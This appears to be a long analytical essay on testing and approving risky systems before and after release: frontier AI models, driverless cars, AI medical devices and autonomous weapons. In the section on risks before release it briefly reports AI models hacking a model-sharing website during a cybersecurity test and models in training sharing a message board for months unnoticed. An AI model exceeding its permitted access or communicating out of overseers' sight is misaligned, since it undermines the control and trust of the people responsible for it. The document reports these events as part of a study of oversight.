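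A British testing law would protect Britain least against models that people can download. The committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more of these models, and that such models are difficult to control after release. Metreweli, who asked on 5 December for independent testing before release to become normal, called releasing such a model "a one-way door". Britain could forbid companies to sell services based on an untested model, but it could hardly stop a criminal from downloading one. For these models, testing before release protects Britain only if the developer's home country requires it or the developer agrees to it. The government is seeking international commitments to such testing through its presidency of the G20 in 2027.

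Countries could also share the work of review, as aviation regulators do when they accept much of one another's checking. Britain would then need fewer testers, but it would depend on the quality of the foreign review. Many countries had accepted the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft first, the European regulator did so a day later, and the FAA the day after that. European officials then reviewed the redesigned aircraft themselves before letting it fly again. They could do this only because they had kept enough engineers to check the American work.

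## Limited release, monitoring and approval of changes

A regulator that lacks the evidence for full approval can grant limited approval. It can restrict where a product is used, let the maker expand that use in steps, require reports of failures, and agree in advance which changes the maker may make. These conditions work well when early failures are small and the maker can still withdraw the product, but neither is certain for frontier AI models.

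### Driverless cars on chosen roads

Restricting where, when and in what circumstances a system may operate leaves fewer situations to test. The delivery robot with 20 operating conditions, each with five possible settings, could encounter about 95 trillion combinations. If its permit fixes ten of those conditions, for example by allowing only dry, flat pavements in daylight, about 9.8 million combinations remain. At one test a second, testing them all would take 113 days instead of three million years.

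Restrictions can also make accidents less severe. According to MarkLines, an automotive information service, the UN's rules for automated lane keeping allow it only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version also limited the speed to 60 km/h.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved broader rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, Regulation 185, on 30 July. It will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

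Under these rules, the maker defines the operating conditions, and within them the car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties, including an audited system for managing safety, credible test methods and continuous monitoring after release. The maker must also submit a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely more on these elements than on tests with strict pass marks.

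Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* adds that miles driven do not count as evidence and that makers must instead show that their test scenarios cover the operating conditions. Foretellix sells software for measuring this coverage. Measuring coverage is a sensible response to the huge distances road testing would require, but it only shows that the maker has covered the situations on its list. For example, a city taxi's operating conditions include stopped school buses, but the list could still omit a car that stops for the bus and then moves off too early.

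Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) describes three layers of regulation under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Type approval checks that the vehicle meets technical standards, authorisation checks that it can drive safely and legally without a driver, and regulators keep powers over it once it is in use. Authorisation covers particular places and circumstances, so a car could qualify for motorways but not for city streets.

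The scheme is not yet running. A consultation on ten draft safety principles closed in September 2026, and CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). A 2018 law also let ministers list vehicles as automated, but they had not listed any by June 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

The European Union also limits the number of vehicles, and since 2022 has allowed some driverless vehicles on the market with no more than 1,500 registrations of each type a year. If 1,500 taxis each drove 40,000 miles in their first year, the expected number of deaths would be six even at ten deaths per 100 million miles, about ten times the rate for human drivers in America. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift the cap, first for cars that park themselves. These may not exceed 30 km/h,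 and can normally switch into or out of automated mode only in a parking space or a designated handover area.

A restriction on operating conditions works only if the system can detect when those conditions no longer hold. A car that may not drive in fog must detect the fog and then stop somewhere safe, but stopping can itself do harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

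A chatbot is much harder to restrict than a car. A car can check its location by satellite, but a chatbot usually has no information about how it is being used except what the user types. If the developer forbids it to help with hacking, a criminal can claim to be a security engineer testing his own network.

### Widening use in stages

Drug companies test a new medicine on a few people before giving it to many, so that a dangerous drug harms only a few. This works only if they wait long enough between steps. In a London trial in 2006, doctors gave the experimental drug TGN1412 to six healthy men in just over an hour. The last man received his dose before the first became seriously ill, and all six suffered organ failure. European guidance now recommends giving a new drug to one person first and waiting before giving it to others.

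If n uses have passed without a failure and the true failure rate is at the upper bound given by the 3/n rule, the next n uses would produce about three failures on average. If the maker doubles the total number of uses at each stage of release, the expected number of failures per stage stays at about three however large the stages become. Going from 10,000 uses to a billion takes about 17 doublings.

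| Uses so far, without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures at that bound in the next stage | Failures at that bound in a further billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 3 | 300,000 |
| 160,000 | 1 in 53,000 | 3 | 19,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.4 million | 3 | 290 |
| 655 million | 1 in 218 million | 3 | 5 |

Releasing a product in stages can prevent many failures when the product is less reliable than its maker thinks. Suppose a program has run 10,000 times without failing, but its true failure rate is one in 100,000 uses. Releasing it for a billion uses at once would cause about 10,000 failures. If the maker instead doubles its use at each stage and stops after any stage with a failure, the program would fail about 1.5 times on average.

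The maker does not always need all 17 stages. If the regulator tolerates one failure in a million uses, three million uses without a failure are enough to meet the limit, and the maker reaches that number after nine doublings.

The calculation assumes that the product stays the same and that each new group of users resembles the earlier ones. A taxi company that doubles its fleet in Phoenix meets this condition fairly well, but one that expands from Phoenix to Minneapolis does not, because its record includes hardly any driving in snow.

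It also assumes that the maker learns of failures before the next stage begins. If each stage lasts a month, all 17 will be over in less than a year and a half. A harm that takes two years to appear, such as a cancer caused by a drug, would go unnoticed until a billion doses had reached patients.

### When a single failure is too many

Staged release limits the number of failures but not the harm each one can do. Three wrong diagnoses are tolerable if they reveal a fault in a medical program, but even one engineered pandemic would be far too many.

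A regulator could try to prevent even one failure by making the stages smaller. Suppose it wants the chance of a failure during each stage to stay below 1 in 1,000. If the failure rate is at the 3/n bound, the maker needs 3,000 safe uses for every new one, so after 10,000 safe uses it may permit only three more. Reaching a billion uses from there would take about 34,500 stages, and the small risks from each stage would still add up. For catastrophic harms, the maker therefore needs strong evidence of some other kind before the first stage.

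Frontier developers release some models in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, but they choose early users they trust. This helps cybersecurity, because companies can use the model to find and fix flaws before criminals can use it to exploit them. But it provides little evidence about misuse. If 10,000 vetted engineers use a model for a month without attacking anyone, this shows that the vetting worked, but criminals could still use the model to do harm. To find out whether they could, the developer would have to pay people to attack its safeguards.

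### Reporting and recall

A company has to find out about failures before it can stop them, and a regulator has to find out even if the company would rather keep quiet. American rules for driverless cars and the main rules for frontier models set these deadlines:

| Who must report | What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car companies in the US | A crash with a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or a person struck outside a vehicle | 5 days |
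| Driverless-car companies in the US | A lesser crash with property damage, such as hitting a parked car | The 15th of the next month |
| Signatories of the EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Signatories of the EU code of practice | A serious security breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
| Signatories of the EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
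| Frontier developers under California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Under American car rules, the deadline for reporting a crash runs from the moment a company hears of it from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, even if the company has not checked the facts, according to NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2026). A company therefore cannot postpone the deadline by investigating slowly.

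The rules are weaker on what companies must report. Some commenters wanted companies to have to report near misses, but NHTSA declined because of the extra work for companies. If a driverless car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the company does not have to report it, because there was no crash. A regulator could learn from near misses before a child is hurt. Companies that constantly record from their cars could also count known types, such as school-bus violations, with relatively little effort.

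Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* says that the UN's draft rules require makers of automated driving systems to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences. In Britain, ministers will have to assess the performance of self-driving vehicles every year, according to the government's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles*.

Regulators can decide in advance how many reports should trigger an investigation. Suppose that a safe version of a medical program would cause about one serious error a month. Five or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 270, so five is a reasonable trigger. The choice of trigger matters less if most errors go unreported. If doctors notice only a fifth of them, a program that has become five times as dangerous will produce about one report a month, which is what the regulator expected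 from a safe one.

In the United States, a manufacturer must recall a vehicle if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. California can also suspend a company's permit to operate driverless cars, and it suspended Cruise's three weeks after the accident in San Francisco. State officials said the company had not told them that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report about the accident with NHTSA. The suspension took the cars off California's roads quickly because Cruise operated all of them itself. The case also shows how much a regulator depends on the company for information about an accident.

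A frontier developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it quickly. Deciding when to do so is harder, because misuse is less visible than a car crash. A criminal who used a chatbot to plan an attack has good reason to hide it, and the victims may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

### Approving changes in advance

A recall often ends with a software update, which also needs checking. American medical regulators face this problem with programs that improve as they learn from new data. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety normally requires a new application. Since 2022, the law has let the maker of a device include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application, and the FDA published detailed guidance for AI devices in December 2024. For the program that reads chest X-rays, a plan would work roughly as follows:

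1. The maker lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the program on new scans or adding a third make of scanner.
2. It describes how it will make and test each one. This includes where the new scans will come from, how it will keep training and test scans apart, what score the new version must reach, and how it will inform hospitals.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. Support for a new scanner might make the program worse on the old ones, for example.
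4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and approves both.
5. The maker can then make the listed changes without a new application if they pass the agreed tests. If a version fails, the maker may not release it under the plan. A change that is not on the list, such as using the program for children, generally needs a new review.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision, under which changes that the provider specified in its first assessment do not trigger another one.

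These plans suit a product that changes occasionally and in predictable ways. Frequent updates require many new test scans. If each check of the X-ray program takes 300 scans that show a collapsed lung, a maker that updates it every month would need 3,600 such scans a year. The maker cannot safely keep reusing the same 300, because after enough attempts it would probably find a version that does well on those scans in particular.

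Experience in use also accumulates too slowly to establish the safety of each new version. Suppose a taxi fleet drives 10 million miles a month and gets new software every month. If one version causes no deaths, the company can conclude from that version's record only that its death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, which is almost 30 times the human rate. The company therefore has to rely on miles driven with older versions.

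The plans require the maker to list its changes in advance, which is also hard for frontier models because a developer who trains a larger model does not know exactly what it will be able to do. For the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could not have written a useful plan that covered everything the new model could do. A plan could still cover narrower changes, such as a stricter filter, or set test scores above which the developer must stop and ask for a new review.

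Makers who build a medical product on another company's frontier model have even less control. If the developer updates or retires the model, the product changes even if the maker does nothing. The maker can ask the developer to keep an old version available, but has to trust the developer to do so.

### Models that nobody can recall

A hospital can avoid that dependence by using a model whose weights the developer has published. The hospital keeps its own copy, which changes only when the hospital decides. But publishing the weights also makes recall impossible. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer cannot update them, restore a safeguard that someone has removed, or find out how people are using them.

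Developers can release a model in stages before publishing it in full. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and looked for signs of misuse before releasing the next. It found no strong evidence of misuse. A developer today could offer a model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights.

Records of a model's use on the developer's servers would understate the risk of publishing it, because the developer's filters and account bans stop working when people run the model themselves. A fairer test is to train the model to stop refusing requests, as an attacker would, and then measure how much harm it could help with. If that risk is acceptable, the developer has good grounds for publishing. If not, a slower release only delays the harm, because no stage can be undone.

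Supporters of publishing models point out that it lets outside researchers study AI closely and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. These substantial benefits probably outweigh the risks for most models. They are a weaker argument for publishing a model whose first serious misuse could kill thousands of people, since the developer could give researchers access without releasing the model to everyone.

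### Risks before release

Conditions on release do not cover the period before release, when employees may use a model for months and it can do damage during testing. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Nobody discovered until afterwards that models in training had for months had access to what amounted to a shared message board.

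The greatest concern is that developers will use each model to build a more capable one, so quickly that people can no longer follow what is happening. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model for AI research (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

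The company also delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

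Outside forecasters expect a much smaller effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives a median estimate that the pretraining delay postpones them by only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours pausing AI research and development.

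The 14-day wait would do more if the company kept to it for every new model. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their figures come from the AI Futures Project's own model, so they are not independent confirmation. But they argue persuasively that the delay would be small because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

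Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer to slow frontier AI development hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of models would follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Even if all research stopped for 14 days after each generation, the delay would total only 84 days.

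These criticisms are strong if the aim is to gain years for safety research. They matter less if the aim is to fix particular weaknesses before training a more dangerous model, because six weeks may be enough to protect the weights better. Outsiders cannot yet judge whether it was enough. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was just a normal gap between training runs. Independent evaluators inside the company could answer that kind of question.

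A 14-day wait is also long enough to run existing tests on a finished model. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of about 15 hours to break into AISI's hardest simulated network. Designing a new test takes far longer. AISI spent five months building that network, so testers would have to start preparing before they knew what a model could do.

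## Testing and legal review of autonomous weapons

No outside regulator licenses weapons. The government that buys a weapon usually oversees its testing, decides whether its use would be lawful, and then uses it. The lack of an outside regulator matters more for an autonomous weapon than for a rifle, because the autonomous weapon's software helps distinguish soldiers from civilians. The main safeguards are a legal review that international law requires and, in the United States, a Pentagon policy that adds realistic testing and approval by senior officials.

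### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so a country that imports a drone must also review it.

The reviewers, usually military lawyers, ask whether a treaty bans this type of weapon, as one does chemical weapons, and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. They also ask whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They consider the weapon's expected use, not every possible misuse, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot a civilian with it.

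Sweden and the United States have reviewed their weapons since 1974, although the United States is not a party to the protocol. Counts over the past decade put the number of states known to have a regular review procedure at roughly 10 to 20, though more than 170 are parties to the protocol. Others may review weapons in secret, since the protocol does not require states to publish their findings and no international body checks them.

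### When test results become legal evidence

A lawyer reviewing a rifle can leave the choice of target to the soldier. With an autonomous weapon, the soldier may choose only a type of target, an area and a period of time, and the software then determines which objects match.

Some critics conclude that autonomous weapons are inherently illegal because software cannot reliably recognise civilians or weigh the harm to them. The University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* replies that this treats the weapon as a combatant. The legal duties remain with the people who plan the attack, and they must take the weapon's expected behaviour into account. This reading of the law is more natural, but it makes testing more important, because commanders cannot take into account behaviour that nobody has measured.

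In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, describes an imaginary drone that circles an area, looks for enemy armoured vehicles and dives into them. In tests it recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but mistakes 10 per cent of school buses for them.

Whether that is good enough depends on where the army uses it. Suppose a group of these drones inspects every vehicle in an area once. If the area has 20 armoured vehicles and one school bus, the drones will attack about 20 armoured vehicles and have a 10 per cent chance of attacking the bus. If it has two armoured vehicles and 50 buses, they will attack about two armoured vehicles and five buses. The error rates are the same in both places, so a reviewer who knows only those rates cannot tell whether an attack would be lawful.

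Trumbull suggests flying the drones at night, when buses are likely to be empty, and keeping them at least 500 feet from schools. A smaller warhead would also reduce the harm to bystanders. These restrictions reduce the danger that the tests revealed, although families may flee by bus at night in wartime. They help less with kinds of vehicle that the testers never showed the drone. If the testers showed it 30 ambulances and it misidentified none of them, its true error rate could still be as high as 10 per cent under the 3/n rule.

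The law sets no maximum error rate. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and it forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. As Trumbull points out, it requires reasonable, good-faith judgements, not certainty. Other weapons also involve uncertainty, since circumstances can change before a long-range missile arrives.

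But autonomy can greatly increase the uncertainty. A drone that searches 100 square miles for 24 hours might find a tank in an empty field or on a crowded street. If the commander does not know which it will be, he or she cannot properly weigh the likely harm to civilians. Legal reviewers therefore need to set limits on the weapon's use when they approve it, much as a regulator approves a driverless car for certain roads.

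### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons is Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 update, told reporters, according to Breaking Defense. Instead, it requires extra checks:

1. Before formal development, three senior officials review the design. They check that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask for instructions. They also check the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review.
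2. The armed service tests the weapon in realistic conditions, including against "adaptive adversaries" who use countermeasures. It also looks for unexpected behaviour.
3. Before the weapon enters use, senior officials review it again. They examine the test results, the training of operators and a full legal review. Tests must also have shown that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.
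4. After that, the service monitors the weapon and tests any changes. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings, or to the countermeasures expected from the enemy, requires both senior reviews again.

The required standard of performance is vague. The service must "minimize" the probability and consequences of failures, which the directive defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The mission requirement is sensible, because without it a weapon that never fires would best meet the standard. But the directive doesn't quantify "acceptable", and neither does the EU's AI Act when it uses the word for residual risk. The directive does make a Pentagon official responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

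Weapons must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't explain what level is appropriate or who decides. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats have defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level depends on the setting. That is true, but the vagueness makes it hard for an outsider to show that a weapon does not meet the requirement.

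Official accounts of the rule differ. In 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive does not require this. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously.

Many weapons are exempt from senior review, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they target equipment and not people. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

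An exemption from senior review can depend on how the military intends to use a weapon rather than on what the weapon can do. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly find and track targets by themselves, although an operator makes the final decision to attack. Such a drone does not need senior review if the military fields it with no autonomous mode. But the remaining safeguard may be little more than a setting or an order. A commander under pressure might want to change it, although the directive forbids this without specific approval.

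The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The service must still test the weapon and review its legality, but senior officials no longer have to confirm that it has done so. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the Pentagon to disclose it.

The rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to them within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, but no new version appears to have been published by early December. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that on 10 June a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses.

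### Cuts to the independent test office

The directive relies heavily on the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The office sets standards, approves the test plans for major weapons, and judges whether the results show that a weapon works in realistic combat, but it does not usually run the tests itself. It is part of the Pentagon but independent of the services that want to buy the weapons.

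In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. This cut its workforce by more than half, from 82 civilians and 12 military staff, according to figures a defence official gave DefenseScoop. The office also lost its authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (2025).

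Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that Hegseth, in his memo, called some of the office's work redundant and said that it slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The services still test their own weapons, and some duplication is plausible in any large bureaucracy.

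But GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the testing of 173 weapon programmes. Even if all 30 civilians did nothing else, each would have to cover about six programmes, up from about two before the cuts.

The office may have to do more work with less money. The Pentagon's budget request in 2026 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate's draft bill would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies that adapt. Testing machine-learning software also takes specialists whom a small office will struggle to recruit and keep.

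### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire automatically under human supervision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. Both airmen died. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that several weaknesses had combined:

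- The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. They covered missiles from around the world, not just those that Iraq might have had.
- The Tornado's identification equipment, which answers a radio signal with a code to show that an aircraft is friendly, had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of the codes it needed.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the full picture of air traffic.
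- The crew's training had concentrated on recognising general threats, not on spotting false alarms.

On 2 April, Patriot displays showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, describes what followed in his book *Army of None*. The units had been keeping their launchers on standby, partly because of the first accident. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired anyway. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

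Before the war, live tests had focused on whether Patriot could hit its targets. It apparently did this well in Iraq, where it engaged nine ballistic missiles. Such tests show little about how often the system will mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and there were around 60 Patriot units, so friendly aircraft may have come within view of a unit millions of times. If this happened two million times, the two shootdowns amount to a failure rate of one in a million. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate was below one in a million would have taken three million passes without a shootdown.

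More testing alone would therefore not have solved the problem. The board noted that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The operators had also learned to trust the software, so their supervision provided less protection than it seemed to.

The board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft and sharing of air traffic information, and more control for operators. The army later revised Patriot's software and training. However, giving operators more control could delay the response to an incoming missile, which may leave them only seconds to act. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably still qualify for the directive's exemption from senior review.

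### Why weapons are harder to test than cars

Weapons tests can mislead for the same reasons as other tests, but an enemy makes the problem worse by trying to create situations that the testers left out. Daniel Patt, a defence researcher, told Congress in 2024 that the success rate of the GPS-guided Excalibur shell in Ukraine had fallen from 70 per cent to 6 per cent within weeks as Russia adapted its jamming. The shell itself had not changed, and an autonomous weapon could suffer a similar drop if the enemy found a decoy that fooled its software.

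Realistic data are also scarce. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles on the roads where the company uses them. But an army may have few pictures of an enemy's newest vehicles, especially under camouflage or in smoke, so it may have to train its software on artificial images. Combat may not provide the missing data either, because the army may be unable to check what a weapon hit behind enemy lines.

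Secrecy makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Pentagon officials have repeatedly declined to say which weapons have gone through the directive's review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Keeping some results secret makes sense, because an enemy could use a published list of errors to decide which decoys to build. That reason applies less to the number of reviews and waivers. The cuts to the Pentagon's test office matter because an independent office with access to secret information could check the tests without publishing them.

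A weapon that learns while in use may no longer behave like the version that lawyers reviewed. The safest solution is to stop it learning in the field. The army can collect data there, retrain the software at a base, test the new version and then install it. American regulators approve similar plans for changes to AI medical devices.

Retesting may still be too slow for a war, because each version needs new trials and an army may want updates every week. The directive encourages automated tests and simulation, which make frequent retesting more practical, but a simulator cannot include an enemy tactic that nobody has seen. The directive also leaves room for argument about when small updates add up to a "substantial" change that needs a new senior review.

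In wartime, delaying a weapon for further testing can lead to deaths. If drones are killing soldiers every day, a commander may reasonably accept a new defensive weapon with a higher failure rate than they would in peacetime. This argument is weaker for a weapon that searches for targets among civilians, because it protects the soldiers while the civilians bear much of the risk.

All these problems are harder to correct because there is no outside regulator. The FAA relied too much on Boeing when it approved the 737 MAX, but it and other countries had the authority to ground the aircraft. The officials who approve a weapon, by contrast, belong to the organisation that wants to use it. Lawsuits are a poor substitute, since American law largely bars claims against the government over combat in wartime.

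### Narrow tasks and human error

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a weapon does not have to work everywhere. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, note that existing highly automated weapons mostly defend against other machines in places with few civilians, such as the open sea. A ship's gun that fires only at small objects approaching very fast has a much easier task than a drone looking for fighters in a city. Testers can cover more of the situations the gun will face, and its mistakes are less likely to kill bystanders.

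This is the strongest reply to the problem of testing, and it supports approving some weapons for limited uses. But the Patriot accidents show that a narrow task can still be hard. Patriot was a defensive system with human supervisors, and it failed because the sky was full of friendly aircraft. A setting can also become cluttered after the weapon has passed its review.

Defenders also point out that people make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer system showed it climbing. A machine that relied on the recorded altitude might not have made that error. Anderson and Waxman add that speed can make attacks more precise, because a target has less time to move and civilians have less time to come near.

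Human performance is a sensible benchmark, as it is for driverless cars, but it is much harder to measure in war because armies have no reliable count of how often soldiers misidentify targets in comparable conditions. Average error rates also don't show how many errors could happen at once. A tired soldier's mistake usually affects one attack, while a software fault could affect every copy of a weapon on the same day.

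Even a weapon with better target recognition could strike the wrong target if people gave it incorrect information. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A weapon that correctly identified the building on its target list would still have hit the school.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon said about reliability

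In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power these weapons. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

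The Pentagon's public argument was mostly about who should decide how the military uses a model. It said it did not want AI weapons that operated without human involvement, but that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. The White House's June memorandum did address reliability. It required AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and said that no company should be able to block the use of a system the armed forces depend on.

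Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability. Commanders have a strong reason to reject a weapon that misses the enemy or attacks their own troops. They have less direct experience of its errors against civilians in enemy territory, and they are least likely to find out about those errors.

Amodei's claim was about today's general-purpose models, so it does not show that a small program built to recognise one type of missile is unreliable. For either kind of system, the useful evidence would be error rates on a defined task, measured in realistic conditions and against people trying to fool it. Anthropic could not produce that evidence alone, because the Pentagon controls the test ranges and knows the missions. The Pentagon would need Anthropic's help to learn how the model fails and what changes with each new version.

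## Proposed international limits on unpredictable weapons

No treaty specifies how predictable an autonomous weapon must be. Researchers and humanitarian organisations have proposed several standards, including a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict and a scale for rating each weapon's risk. Governments negotiating in Geneva drafted a version of the ban but dropped it in September 2026. In November they agreed to spend two more years on a text, without deciding whether it would be binding.

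### Borrowing from environmental law

A company that wants to build a dam usually has to study beforehand how the dam might affect the river and the people downstream. Under the precautionary principle, a government can also restrict the project without proof of serious harm. In *Autonomy and Uncertainty*, Nehal Bhuta and Stavros-Evdokimos Pantazopoulos (2016) propose adding both ideas to the weapons reviews that Article 36 requires.

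In an impact assessment of a drone that searches for tanks, reviewers might ask which civilian vehicles the drone could mistake for tanks, how it would behave under jamming, and whether a less autonomous weapon could do the same job. Under a precautionary approach, a lack of answers would be a reason to restrict the drone.

This proposal has the advantage of building on a duty to review weapons that most countries already have, but countries can keep these reviews secret. Environmental assessments work partly because the people at risk can read them and object, whereas an army will not consult the people who live where it expects to fight.

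### Banning weapons that nobody can predict

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The ICRC's main reason was that such weapons are indiscriminate.

The difficulty is deciding what "sufficiently" means. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out that a ban needs a cut-off because predictability is a matter of degree. They add that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do very little harm.

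A predictable weapon can still be too dangerous. If good tests show that a drone attacks one in ten of the school buses it detects, its commander can predict the average harm quite accurately, but should not use it near a school. A ban on unpredictable weapons therefore has to work alongside rules on how much harm is acceptable.

The ICRC (2026) proposed further limits in an August working paper. The proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A school that soldiers are using as a barracks, by contrast, is a military target only because of that use, which can end within hours and may not be visible from the air. Under the restriction, software would not have to make some of the hardest judgements, but a drone limited to attacking tanks could still misidentify a bus as one.

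### Rating a weapon with a risk matrix

Blanchard and colleagues would rate each weapon in the setting where an army plans to use it. They adapt a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which breaks risk down into four parts. Take Charles Trumbull's imaginary drone, which hunts armoured vehicles but mistakes 10 per cent of school buses for them. A reviewer might describe its risk as follows:

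- **Hazard**, the source of harm: the drone selects its own targets, carries explosives and flies for hours without supervision.
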